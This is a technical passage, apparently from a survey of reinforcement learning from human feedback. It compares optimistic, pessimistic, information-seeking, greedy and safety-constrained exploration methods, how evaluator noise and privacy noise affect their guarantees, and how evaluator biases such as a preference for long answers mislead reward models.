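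Comparing B with C gives up the most expected reward, since the learner estimates them to be 0.2 and 2.0 worse than A. Neither answer would immediately raise B or C above A. If the evaluator prefers B, the estimate for C falls to about −1.6 and the estimate for B rises only to 0.86. If the evaluator prefers C, C's estimate rises to about 0.85, still below A's. The learner would need several such answers before its behaviour changed.

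### Three kinds of harm

A learner can go wrong by showing people bad responses while it learns, by deploying a policy whose reward it overestimates, or by never finding a better policy. Bad responses during learning matter much less if only paid evaluators read them. A policy with an overestimated reward can reach millions of people before anyone notices the error. Failing to find a better policy harms nobody directly, but users keep getting worse answers than they could have had.

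Pessimism mainly guards against deploying an overrated policy. Using it to choose which responses people see also limits bad responses during learning. But the learner is then more likely to miss improvements, because if it shows only responses it already understands well, it never finds out how good the others are.

Optimism guards against missing a better response. Its regret bound limits the total loss during learning but not the loss from any one response, so a learner can stay within the bound and still show somebody a response with a reward of −5. The learner can also overrate its current policy until it has collected enough answers, which means a developer who stops early may deploy a bad policy.

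Information seeking makes the reward model more accurate, which helps the developer choose a policy later. But it does not limit how bad the responses in the questions may be, and it may use questions on responses that no good policy would produce.

A developer can use different rules for different audiences, letting the learner explore when its outputs go to paid evaluators and making it cautious about what it gives to users.

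### A main agent and an enhancer

Xiong and colleagues split the work between two policies. In each round, the main agent is the best policy for the current reward estimate under the KL penalty, with no adjustment for uncertainty. The second policy, called the enhancer, writes the other response in each comparison. It is the policy whose value relative to the main agent is most uncertain, subject to the limit

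β · KL(enhancer ‖ main agent) ≤ uncertainty about the difference in value.

Because the main agent is optimal for the estimated reward, β times the divergence on the left-hand side equals the learner's expected loss in value, including the KL penalty, from using the enhancer instead. The limit therefore admits only policies that could plausibly be as good as the main agent, whereas infomax has no such requirement.

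In the three-response example, suppose the reference policy writes A, B and C equally often and β = 0.1. The main agent then writes A 88% of the time and B 12%. With a margin of one standard deviation, the enhancer writes C about 98% of the time, because C is by far the most uncertain response and could just barely be as good as A. Most comparisons are therefore between A and C.

Xiong and colleagues prove that at least one of the main agents comes within ε of the best policy after roughly d²/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithms and a constant that depends on the noise model. This holds even if the learner starts with no data. But the bound counts only the main agent's loss, so the enhancer can write responses as poor as C without affecting it. That is reasonable if only paid evaluators read the enhancer's responses, but much less so if users do.

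The theorem also assumes roughly d log d rounds of data collection, where d is the number of features. With 4,096 features, that is more than 30,000 rounds, but the experiments used three rounds.

Nobody can calculate the enhancer exactly for a neural network, so developers use rougher ways of making the two responses differ. Anthropic paired models from different stages of training, and Meta also varied the randomness of sampling for Llama 2. In their larger experiment, Xiong and colleagues used best-of-8 selection from the main agent's responses. The resulting policy has a KL divergence of at most 1.2 from the main agent, so it stays close to that agent. This method doesn't estimate uncertainty, and it favours responses that already look good.

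They trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, with a larger reward model in place of human evaluators. The trained model improved in each of the three rounds and overtook a version trained by DPO on fixed data in the second round. Its final win rate against GPT-4 was 30.5%, or 24.2% after correcting for the judge's preference for long answers, so part of the improvement came from longer answers.

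### A leader and a follower

The MaxMinLCB algorithm of Pásztor and colleagues chooses both responses together, as moves in a game between a leader and a follower. For every pair, it calculates a lower confidence bound on the probability that the first response beats the second. The leader picks the first response to maximize this bound, given that the follower will then pick the second to minimize it. A lower bound on the first response's chance of winning gives an upper bound on the second's, so the algorithm is pessimistic about the leader's response and optimistic about the follower's.

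The three-response example shows how this works if we apply the margin to the reward difference instead of the probability. Measured against the rival that could beat it by the most, A could be 0.41 below B, B could be 0.81 below A, and C could be 4.0 below A. The leader picks A and the follower picks B, so the evaluator doesn't see C. With a margin of two standard deviations, the follower picks C instead.

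Here the regret includes the losses from both responses, so the bound of order γ_T √T also limits the total harm to the evaluator. This guarantee is stronger than the one Xiong and colleagues give, but it still allows individual responses to be very bad.

Pásztor and colleagues compared MaxMinLCB with the optimistic and information-seeking learners on the same eight tasks. MaxMinLCB had lower regret than the information-seeking learner on all eight, and much lower regret on most. It had lower regret than the optimistic learner on four tasks and higher regret on the other four. It did better than the optimistic learner on two difficult functions with many local peaks (regret of 56 against 65 on Ackley, and 113 against 134 on Eggholder) and worse on a smooth one (125 against 106 on Matyas). The game is also harder to solve than a simple maximisation, and is NP-hard in general. The tests on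 standard functions avoided this by using a grid of 100 points.

### Adding new comparisons to fixed data

Most developers start with some comparisons. According to Xiong and colleagues, Meta began training Llama 2 with 1.5 million existing comparisons, collected about 1.4 million more, and kept the old ones in the mixture throughout.

A good fixed dataset reduces the need for deliberate exploration. Xiong and colleagues prove that if the existing comparisons already give reasonable coverage of the difference between the best policy and the reference policy, the enhancer can simply be the reference policy. Evaluators then compare the main agent's current best guess with an ordinary response, and don't have to read responses chosen for being uncertain. The coverage term in the bound depends on the old and new comparisons together. As the main agent approaches the best policy, the new comparisons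 cover the responses that matter most.

The test used a 3-billion-parameter model, with a 13-billion-parameter reward model serving as the evaluator and providing the true reward. Every method used 77,000 comparisons in total. The hybrid method started with 25,000 fixed comparisons and collected the other 52,000 over three rounds. Multi-step rejection sampling used no new labels from the evaluator. It learned a reward model from the fixed data, generated new responses in stages, and labeled them with that reward model.

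| Method | New answers | True reward, familiar prompts | True reward, unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed data | 0 | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| Multi-step rejection sampling | 0 | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| Hybrid | 52,000 | 2.67 | 2.46 |

New answers helped, but most of the improvement over DPO didn't require them. On familiar prompts, the method without new answers achieved 0.44 of the 0.52 gain. GPT-4 also compared both the hybrid method and multi-step rejection sampling with DPO. On familiar prompts, the hybrid method scored 65% and multi-step rejection sampling scored 57%. On unfamiliar prompts, they scored 59% and 60%, respectively. Each score comes from only 100 prompts and counts a tie as half a win.

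Much of the benefit therefore came from training on the model's recent responses, regardless of who labelled them. Xiong and colleagues still prefer new human labels where a developer can afford them, because a fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the data that reward model was trained on.

### Safety constraints during learning

A regret bound limits total loss, so it does not distinguish small losses over a thousand rounds from one large loss with the same total. Safety constraints instead set a minimum standard. Evaluators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the learner looks for the most helpful policy whose average harmlessness meets a threshold. A policy's margin is the amount by which its average harmlessness exceeds that threshold.

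Two methods published in April and November 2026 differ in when this constraint holds. In the earlier one, Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attach a price to violations. The policy maximises

helpfulness + λ · (harmlessness − threshold),

and the price λ rises when the policy is below the threshold and falls when it is above. The method only assumes that some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare. It doesn't have to start from one, so it may be unsafe until the price has risen far enough.

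Liu and colleagues prove that the average violation over all rounds shrinks towards zero, but this does not guarantee that each policy is safe. A learner that is 0.1 below the threshold in every odd round and 0.1 above it in every even round has an average violation of zero, yet half of its policies are unsafe.

*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) avoids this cancellation by adding up only the shortfalls, which would give the same learner an average violation of 0.05 per round. Its method is for control tasks with an adversary and doesn't use human feedback. The method keeps the total shortfall growing more slowly than the number of rounds, but not necessarily at zero. The learner is optimistic about both reward and safety, so it may violate the constraint while learning where the limits are.

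The November method has a stricter aim. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, require every policy that the learner runs to satisfy the constraints, including those it runs only to collect data. The learner maximises

helpfulness + ρ · Σ log(margin),

where ρ is a small positive weight and the sum is over the constraints. The logarithm falls without limit as a margin approaches zero. Its slope is ρ/margin, so when a margin shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05, the push away from the limit becomes ten times stronger. Each round has three steps:

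1. The current policy writes a batch of responses, and evaluators say whether each is acceptable. The learner uses the noise model to turn these answers into an estimate of each margin, then subtracts an allowance for error.
2. Slightly altered versions of the policy respond to the same prompts, and evaluators compare their responses with the originals for helpfulness and harmlessness. This shows which changes to the policy would improve each quality. Each pair uses the same random seed, so the two responses are identical until the policies choose different words, which makes the estimates less noisy.
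3. The learner updates the policy, with a step small enough that no margin can lose more than half its value.

The learner is thus pessimistic about safety but adds no bonus or penalty to helpfulness.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy in every round satisfies every constraint, including the altered versions in step 2. The learner also ends up close to the best policy that satisfies the constraints. The proof requires a known starting policy that already meets every threshold by a margin, such as a model fine-tuned on good examples. Developers have to establish by other means that the starting policy does this. The proof also assumes that the noise model is correct and that, near the limits, there is always a single change to the policy that improves all the constraints at risk of violation.

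The constraints apply to a policy's average, not to each response. Suppose the rewards in the three-response example measured harmlessness and the threshold were 0.5. A policy that writes A 90% of the time and C 10% has an estimated average of 0.80. Subtracting a margin of one standard deviation leaves 0.58, so the policy would pass, even though one response in ten has an estimated reward of −1. The learner can explore only because the constraints apply to the average, but they don't protect the person who receives C. If a single response could be catastrophic, the developer needs a separate rule for individual responses.

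### The cost in human answers

For a policy with d adjustable parameters, getting within about ε of the best safe policy takes on the order of

ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷

human answers, ignoring constants and logarithms. Halving ε requires between 128 and 256 times as many. Chen and colleagues emphasise that the leading term, ε⁻⁸, doesn't depend on d, but it is the larger one only when ε is below 1/d⁵. With eight parameters and ε = 0.1, the second term is about 3,300 times the first, and the total is about 330 billion answers.

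Safety on average also requires many answers. Liu and colleagues also have a method that compares the current policy with an altered version. To halve its bound on the average violation, a developer needs about 16 times as many rounds and 16 times as many evaluators per question, or about 256 times as many answers. Judging by these bounds, the number of answers grows no faster as ε shrinks when safety is required in every round than when it is required only on average.

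Chen and colleagues used this method as the baseline in two experiments. The first was an artificial problem with six states, three actions and three constraints. About two-thirds of the baseline's policies violated a constraint, while none of the new method's policies did. The baseline got closer to the highest reward, partly by using policies that the constraints forbid.

The second experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model, but adjusted only eight parameters. Existing reward models simulated the evaluators, whose answers followed the Bradley–Terry model. The new method kept its estimated margin positive throughout all three runs and raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74. The baseline reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies had a negative estimated margin, and the worst was 0.51 below the threshold. Counting only its safe policies, the baseline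 still averaged 2.86. A developer who only cares about the final policy might therefore do better with the baseline, as long as evaluators can safely read its outputs during training and someone checks the policy before release.

Each question in this experiment had 256 simulated evaluators. Each of the 300 rounds had 1,024 responses to judge and 512 pairs to compare on two qualities, so a full run uses about 157 million answers. No developer could collect that many from people to adjust eight parameters. The result usefully shows that safe exploration is possible from comparisons, but practical use would require estimating the margins from far fewer answers, probably with a learned model of harmlessness. Relying on such a model would bring back the reward-model errors that the method was designed to avoid.

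### When greedy sampling is enough

In October 2025, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* challenged the need for optimism or pessimism under a KL penalty. In each online round, its greedy learner compares a response from the best policy for the current reward estimate with one from the reference policy. The learner matches the log T regret of the best optimistic methods without calculating a confidence set.

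This works because, for rewards between 0 and 1, the KL penalty keeps each response's probability within a factor of exp(1/β) of its probability under the reference policy, as explained in the previous section. The limit applies in both directions, so the learner also keeps some probability on every response that the reference policy might write.

The learner still explores, because the reference policy generates half of the responses. If that policy produces A, B and C equally often, C is the second response in a third of all comparisons, however bad it looks. The regret doesn't include these responses, so, as with the enhancer, the guarantee covers only the learner's own policy, not everything the evaluator reads.

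This guarantee weakens as β decreases, because the regret bound contains the factor exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.02. Optimistic methods can avoid this factor.

A simple example shows why the penalty's strength matters so much. Suppose the reference policy generates one excellent response, with a reward of 1, once in a million times, and all its other responses have a reward of 0. The greedy learner also scores the excellent response 0 until it appears in a comparison. Each round includes two responses, so this takes about 500,000 rounds on average. The losses in the table include the KL penalty.

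| β | How often the best policy writes the excellent response | Loss per round before it appears | Total loss over 500,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003% | 0.0000017 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.0022 | 1,100 |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 0.31 | 155,000 |

Missing the response hardly matters at β = 1, because even the best policy would almost never write it. It matters a great deal when the penalty is weak, because at β = 0.05 the best policy would write almost nothing else. In both cases, the greedy learner has to wait until it samples the response by chance. Xie and colleagues found the same problem in online DPO. An optimistic learner would give the untried response a high score and test it much sooner, provided it could find that response among all the ones a language model might write.

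In the experiments in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, the greedy learner had only slightly more regret than two optimistic learners with bonuses of different sizes. But β was 1, which leaves little for optimism to add, so the experiments don't test a weak penalty. In the three-response example, a greedy policy with β = 1 and a uniform reference would produce B 42% of the time and C 7%, so it would keep collecting evidence about both without a bonus.

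With fixed data, the greedy method needs comparisons that cover the reference policy, whereas pessimistic methods can work with coverage of only the best policy. If the comparisons came from other models, they may not cover the reference policy well. The paper also includes a version for evaluators whose choices don't come from any single reward function. In that version, the constant in the bound is already about 95,000 at β = 1, compared with 120 under the Bradley–Terry model.

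Greedy sampling is therefore a reasonable choice when the KL penalty is strong relative to the range of the rewards and the reference policy already writes good responses fairly often. Many language models meet the second condition on everyday requests, which may be why bonuses added so little in the experiments described earlier. They are less likely to meet it on hard mathematics problems, where a bonus helped more. On fixed data with a weak KL penalty, greedy training can fail badly, as in the four-response example from the previous section.

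## How answer noise sets the strength of the guarantees

The guarantees in the earlier sections contain constants that depend on how random the evaluator's answers are. These constants can change the number of comparisons required from thousands to billions, even if the evaluator follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

### The information in one answer

Suppose the evaluator picks the first of two responses with probability p. If the reward gap between them grows slightly, p grows by p(1 − p) times as much, because p(1 − p) is the slope of the logistic curve. The variance of the answer, coded as 1 or 0, is also p(1 − p). The information that one answer carries about the gap (its Fisher information) is the squared slope divided by the variance:

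[p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p).

Near-ties give the most information about the gap even though their answers are the noisiest, because the curve is steepest there and the information depends on the square of the slope. Lopsided comparisons have almost no noise, but their answers hardly change when the gap does. The last column of the table gives the number of comparisons of the same pair needed to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.1.

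| Reward gap | Chance of picking the better response | p(1 − p) | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 510 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 2.2 million |

At a gap of 10, the evaluator picks the worse response about once in 22,000 comparisons. Only the frequency of these errors distinguishes a gap of 10 from a gap of 9 or 11.

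Near-ties aren't always the best questions for a learner to ask. With a linear reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out, the information about the weights also depends on how much the features of the two responses differ. If there is one feature with a true weight of 1, and the responses differ by x units of it, the information about the weight is x²p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the evaluator picks the better response. This is 0.0025 at x = 0.1, where the evaluator is almost guessing, and 0.17 at x = 5, where the answer is almost certain. It peaks at 0.44 when x is about 2.4, so the most informative question about the weight is a fairly easy one, for which the evaluator picks the better response 92% of the time.

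Another reason expected information gain favours easy questions is that one answer can mostly settle which reply is better. The question about the legal replies had an expected gain of 0.71 bits, although p(1 − p) is only 0.05 whichever reply is better. The quantity p(1 − p) measures how well an answer refines the learner's estimate of a gap whose rough size it already knows, but here the learner didn't know which reply was better. After the first answer, further answers about the same two replies would reveal the exact size of the gap only slowly.

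When the learner's uncertainty about the gap is small, the two measures are related by

I ≈ p(1 − p) · Var(gap) / (2 ln 2).

For the nearly identical summaries, Var(gap) is zero, so the gain is zero despite the high p(1 − p).

### The constant in the pessimistic bound

For pessimistic maximum likelihood, Zhu and colleagues summarise the effect of noise in the constant

γ = 1 / (2 + exp(−LB) + exp(LB)),

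where L is the greatest length of a response's feature vector and B the greatest length of the weight vector. This is the slope of the logistic curve at a gap of LB. (It has nothing to do with γ_T, the maximum information gain.) The radius of the confidence set is

f = C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ),

where C is a constant. The coverage penalty and the bound on suboptimality are both proportional to f.

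Raising LB from 1 to 5 cuts γ from about 0.197 to 0.0066, a factor of 30. Because γ is squared, keeping the first term under the root the same takes about 875 times as many comparisons. If the f of 0.3 in the humour and detail example was for LB = 1, the same data at LB = 5 would give an f of about 8.9, and the margin for one unit of detail would rise from 0.32 to 9.4. If L is 1, no weight can exceed 5, so this interval rules out almost nothing and a pessimistic learner would stay with its default response.

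The bound may even be too generous. If each response's features can have length L, the gap between two rewards can reach 2LB. Zhu and colleagues use 2LB in their theorem for rankings split into pairs, which also covers a single comparison because it is a ranking of two responses. With 2LB, the same change from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of comparisons by about 5.3 million. Their theorem for rankings fitted as a whole uses exp(−4LB), which is about two in a billion at LB = 5.

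On the other hand, the square makes the bound overstate how many comparisons are needed. The bound combines the flattest slope, which occurs at the largest gap, with the noisiest answers, which occur at a gap of zero, although no single comparison has both. If every comparison had a gap of LB and the dataset were large, the number of comparisons needed would grow as 1/γ, rising by a factor of 30 instead of 875.

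### The constant in the optimistic bound

In the optimistic bounds of Pásztor and colleagues, the corresponding constant is κ, the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) over the gaps that can occur. It affects their guarantee for MaxMinLCB in three places:

- The safety factor b_T grows like √κ.
- In the formula for s_T, the uncertainty about a particular pair, λκ plays the part of the noise variance. A larger κ makes each answer narrow the interval less.
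- The constant in front of the regret bound grows like κ^1.5 when κ is large.

Multiplying the first and last of these gives a bound that grows as κ², apart from the effect of κ on γ_T. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) calculate in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* that κ exceeds 22,000 when rewards run from −5 to 5, so κ² is about 485 million.

How much this matters depends on the task. The people who repeated their comparisons in the memory study behaved roughly as if the typical gap were 1.4, at which 1/(p(1 − p)) is only about 6. But if a question has a single correct answer, nearly every evaluator will prefer it to a wrong one. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a case where the older guarantees become useless.

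### How the exponential factor arises online

An optimistic learner's regret depends on the errors in its reward estimates. The evaluator's answers, however, directly limit only the errors in its predicted probabilities. As Chen and colleagues explain, the usual proofs convert one into the other by dividing by the slope:

reward error ≈ probability error / p(1 − p).

For example, a response that wins 99.9% of its comparisons has a reward 6.9 above its opponent's, and one that wins 99.99% has a reward 9.2 above. The probabilities differ by 0.0009 and the rewards by 2.3. Near 50%, the same difference in probability corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.0036. If rewards can differ by up to R_max, an error in the estimated probability can become an error in reward about exp(R_max) times as large in the worst case.

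Once the learner knows that one response is much better than another, its estimate of the gap between them can be far from the truth and still predict the human's answers almost perfectly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this effect saturation in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*.

The factor partly reflects how the learner picks its comparisons. If it always compares its current response with a poor one, the current response will win almost every time, as in Li and Yan's example of two good responses that both beat a third. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in language models trained by iterative DPO, where win rates against the weaker starting model hid most of the difference between two trained models. One was trained on comparisons among its own responses, and the other on comparisons between its responses and the starting model's. After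 two rounds, they beat the starting model 86.95% and 86.83% of the time, but their average rewards were −3.35 and −4.09.

### Algorithms that reduce the dependence on reward range

A learner can avoid saturation by comparing good responses with other good responses. Li and Yan do this by comparing each policy with the one before it. Chen and colleagues' method, SE-POPO, updates the opponent less often:

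1. A fixed policy, the sampler, writes the second response in every comparison. At first this is the reference policy.
2. The learner trains a policy to beat the sampler. Its optimistic bonus is the highest plausible win rate against the sampler, not the highest plausible reward.
3. After a set number of comparisons, the trained policy becomes the new sampler, and the process repeats.

While the sampler is poor, the learner only has to find a response that wins well over half the time, not the best one. Such a response improves the reward by some constant amount. After about R_max such stages, the sampler is good enough that the important comparisons are close. Chen and colleagues prove that when a response is at most one point better than the sampler's, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R_max times its shortfall in win probability, so converting between the two no longer involves an exponential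 factor.

The number of comparisons then grows as R_max⁷/ε², where ε is the permitted suboptimality. This was the first polynomial bound for online RLHF under the Bradley–Terry model. However, R_max⁷ is about 450 times exp(R_max) at R_max = 10, and is smaller only when R_max exceeds about 21. The older bounds have other constants and sometimes larger exponents, so this comparison does not settle which guarantee is better in practice. The proof also requires the KL penalty to weaken as the number of comparisons grows.

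In their experiments, Chen and colleagues used a simplified bonus to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds, with a reward model as the evaluator. On new prompts of the same kind, SE-POPO won 73.3% of comparisons, XPO 73.0% and iterative DPO 72.4%. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rates were 40.1%, 38.2% and 36.1%. The gains are consistent but small, and three rounds with one evaluator cannot show how the methods scale with the reward range.

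Two papers from September 2026 keep the exponential factor but confine it to a part of the regret that grows very slowly. Ben Yahmed and colleagues' algorithm, GINOP, chooses both responses at once. It picks the pair with the highest value of

r̂(A) + r̂(B) + w(A, B),

where r̂ is the estimated reward and w(A, B) is the full width of the confidence interval for the difference between the two rewards. The width is zero when A and B are the same response, so the bonus pushes the learner to compare different ones.

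The proof uses a convenient property of comparisons. When both responses are nearly the best, the gap is close to zero and the slope is close to its maximum of 1/4. The slope can be flat only if the gap is large, and then one of the responses must be much worse than the best, so the round also adds a lot of regret. Ben Yahmed and colleagues turn this into an inequality for the total regret R,

R ≤ a + b√R, which implies R ≤ 2a + b².

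Here a grows like √T and does not depend on κ, while the κ-dependent term b² grows only logarithmically with T. For a linear reward with d features, the result is about 2d√T + κd³, ignoring constants and logarithms. The leading term matches the best possible rate, so in the long run comparisons are about as informative as direct scores.

With ten features and rewards from −5 to 5, κd³ is about 22 million and remains the larger term for more than a trillion rounds. In simulations with 30 responses and 2,000 rounds, however, GINOP had lower regret than most existing methods, including MaxMinLCB. The exception was a phased algorithm that Kayal and colleagues published in 2025, which had also removed κ and did about equally well. Ben Yahmed and colleagues attribute the other methods' higher regret to κ in their confidence intervals, which makes them explore too much.

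Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, SI-CDB, also handles prompts that change from round to round. It first picks the response A with the highest estimated reward. It then picks the response B, and a plausible reward function r, that maximise

r̂(B) + 2[(r(B) − r(A)) − (r̂(B) − r̂(A))].

The bracket is the amount by which the learner may have underestimated B relative to A. The proof separates rounds with small reward errors from rounds with large ones. The small-error rounds contribute most of the regret over a long run, and their total regret depends only polynomially on the reward range. The number of large-error rounds is exponential in the range but grows only like log T.

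Both algorithms can show evaluators poor responses. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, both would ask evaluators to compare A with C if the margins were one standard deviation, even though C has by far the lowest estimated reward. Both also have to search over every plausible reward function, and nobody yet knows how to do that efficiently for a large neural network.

### Reward scale and evaluator consistency

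So far the reward has had a definite scale, but comparisons do not reveal one. Suppose the chance of preferring A to B is

σ((r(A) − r(B)) / τ),

where the temperature τ is higher for a less consistent evaluator. Doubling τ and every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If an evaluator picks A 73% of the time, the gap could be 1 and the temperature 1, or the gap could be 5 and the temperature 5. The evaluator may have a mild preference and answer carefully, or have a strong preference and answer carelessly.

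Asking the same question again only measures the 73% more precisely. Adding evaluators helps a little if they all have the same underlying reward. If one picks A 73% of the time and another picks it 88% of the time, the first has twice the temperature of the second, but the overall scale is still unknown. Determining the scale takes a different kind of information, such as how much someone would pay for the better answer. Zhu and colleagues set the temperature to 1, which amounts to choosing a unit for the reward.

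Assuming the wrong temperature often doesn't change how a learner ranks policies. If a developer assumes a temperature of 1 when the true one is 2, the estimated weights and the width of the confidence set are both half what they should be. In the humour and detail example, the interval for detail would run from 0.48 to 1.12 instead of from about 0.97 to 2.23, and would probably exclude the true weight. But every estimate and margin shrinks by the same factor, so optimistic and pessimistic learners still rank the policies as they would with the correct temperature.

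The temperature matters once something else fixes the scale, as the limit LB does in the confidence set. If a developer assumes LB is 1 when it is really 5, the main part of the radius is 30 times smaller than the proof requires, and the limit on the weights may exclude the true weights.

The scale of the reward also matters when the KL penalty's weight β is fixed, because the policy depends on the reward divided by β. In the earlier example at β = 0.1, per-response pessimism made the funnier answer about 560 times less likely relative to the more detailed one. Doubling the assumed temperature doubles the penalties and squares this factor, to about 310,000. Tuning β by trial and error will partly correct for this, but the chosen β may not suit a reward model with a different scale.

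Information gain is sensitive to the temperature when the learner starts with a belief about the size of the rewards. Suppose the true temperature is 1. The learner believes that the rewards of the legal replies differ by 3 and that those of two similar replies differ by 0.5, but it doesn't know which reply in each pair has the higher reward.

| Assumed temperature | Legal replies (bits) | Similar replies (bits) |
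|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.005 |

A learner that assumes a temperature of 0.1 rates the two questions almost equally, so it may waste its question budget on hard ones. It also gives the answers too much weight. After one answer about the similar replies, it assigns a 99.3% probability to the chosen reply being better, when it should assign 62%. A learner that assumes a temperature of 3 gives the answers too little weight. If the stopping rule described earlier requires an expected gain of at least 0.2 bits per question, this learner won't even ask about the legal replies.

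### Noise added for privacy

Developers sometimes add noise to protect evaluators' privacy, because a person's preference between two replies about an illness or an election may reveal something personal. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, study randomised response, in which each answer may be randomly flipped before it leaves the evaluator. The developer never sees the original, so the evaluator can deny having given any particular answer.

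The chance of reporting the true answer is α = e^ε / (e^ε + 1), where ε is the privacy parameter. At ε = 1, the method flips about 27% of the answers, which guarantees that any reported answer is at most e^ε, or about 2.7, times as likely under one true preference as under the other. A smaller ε gives more privacy and more flips.

The learner can correct for the flips because it knows their rate. If the evaluator really prefers A with probability p, the reported answer is A with probability

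αp + (1 − α)(1 − p) = (1 − α) + (2α − 1)p.

The learner fits the reward using this probability in place of p. At ε = 1, the probability ranges from 0.27 to 0.73 instead of from 0 to 1, so the curve is less than half as steep.

Wu and colleagues combine the corrected fit with pessimism when the data is fixed and with optimism when it is collected online. In both cases, n comparisons count as only (2α − 1)²n in their bounds.

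| ε | Answers flipped | Comparisons needed for the same bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 1.7 times as many |
| 1 | 27% | 4.7 times as many |
| 0.5 | 38% | 17 times as many |
| 0.1 | 48% | 400 times as many |

The rates under the KL penalty are still 1/n for fixed data and log T online. Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound for fixed data that matches their result up to logarithmic factors, so no algorithm can improve on it by more than those factors.

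How much information a comparison loses depends on its gap. Dividing the squared slope by the variance of the reported answer shows that, at ε = 1, information falls by a factor of 4.7 for a near-tie and about 21 for a gap of 3. The lopsided comparison loses more because its original answer was almost free of noise, and the flips now outnumber the rare upsets that revealed the size of the gap.

Ignoring the flips would bias the reward. At ε = 1, an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit would estimate a true gap of 1 as 0.43 and a true gap of 3 as 0.89, and would never estimate a gap above 1. Changing the temperature can't correct this because it scales every gap by the same factor, while the flips shrink large gaps much more than small ones.

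## Evaluators who do not fit the noise model

The guarantees for optimism and pessimism hold only if the confidence set contains the true reward, and the proof that it does assumes that evaluators answer according to the noise model. Real evaluators share habits, disagree with one another and occasionally lie. Fitting a reward to their answers still finds the function whose predictions come closest to those answers, and more data shrink the confidence set around that function. If the function isn't the true reward, the true reward eventually falls outside the set.

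### A bias towards long responses

Suppose a developer can make a model's answers short, which is the default, or long. The long version is 0.2 worse for users because it wastes their time. But evaluators consistently add 0.5 to the reward of long answers, perhaps because length looks like effort. They therefore choose as if the long version were 0.3 better, and pick it 57% of the time instead of 45%. If the comparisons cover length as well as they covered detail in the earlier example, the margin is again 0.32 after 400 comparisons, and it halves each time the number of comparisons quadruples.

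| Comparisons | Confidence interval for the long version | Contains the true value (−0.2) | Pessimistic choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.33 to 0.93 | Yes | Short |
| 400 | −0.02 to 0.62 | No | Short |
| 1,600 | 0.14 to 0.46 | No | Long |
| 6,400 | 0.22 to 0.38 | No | Long |

The pessimistic learner chooses correctly when it has little data but incorrectly once it has plenty. Its penalty shrinks as more comparisons bear on length, and here many do, so the penalty is too small to remove the bias. The proof fails at the step that requires a policy's lowest plausible value not to exceed its true value. At 1,600 comparisons, the lowest plausible value of the long version is 0.14.

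An optimistic learner can keep asking questions, but every new answer has the same bias. Its regret bound limits the loss in each round to the width of the interval. That width shrinks towards zero while the learner keeps losing 0.2 per round, so the bound eventually fails.

Expected information gain counts the biased answers as informative, because it measures how far the learner's belief will move, regardless of whether it moves towards the truth. Suppose the learner starts with equal odds on the long version being 0.2 worse or 0.3 better. Each answer has an expected gain of about 0.011 bits. After 400 answers the learner has gained almost one bit, and the odds typically favour the wrong reward by about 240,000 to one.

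*BA-DPO* (2026), which adjusts direct preference optimisation for biased annotators, proves that a reward model can represent such a bias exactly. For example, a bonus for length that every annotator shares depends only on the prompt and the response, so it is a valid reward function, and the comparisons can't distinguish it from a real preference for length. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that reward models will learn biases from conditions that raters share in the same way, and that more data would not reliably help, whereas neural networks can tolerate a good deal of random error.

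Some evidence suggests that reward models favor superficial features more than the people who trained them do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated such features in responses and found that preference models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. Policy training magnifies any such error exponentially, as explained in the first section. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a simple case in which training on a reward that looks predictive lowers the share of acceptable responses.

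Comparisons cancel biases that affect both options equally, such as an evaluator's generous mood or the drifting offset that Kirschner and Krause studied. A preference for whichever response comes first doesn't cancel, but showing the pair in random order turns it into noise. If coming first adds 0.5 to a response's perceived reward and the true gap is 1, an evaluator shown pairs in random order picks the better response 72% of the time, compared with 73% without the bias. Neither comparison nor random ordering corrects length bias, because length is a property of the response itself.

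A developer could instead allow for bias explicitly. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the standard approach, which values each policy by the worst reward in an "ambiguity set" around the learned one. This set does not necessarily shrink as data accumulate. If the developer allows for a bias of up to 0.5 in either direction, the interval for the long version never becomes narrower than −0.2 to 0.8, and a pessimistic learner keeps the short version. However, the learner also rejects every real improvement that looks smaller than 0.5. To choose the bias limit well, the developer needs evidence from outside the comparisons, such as whether users who got the short answer completed their task.

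### How sensitive reward inference is to a wrong model

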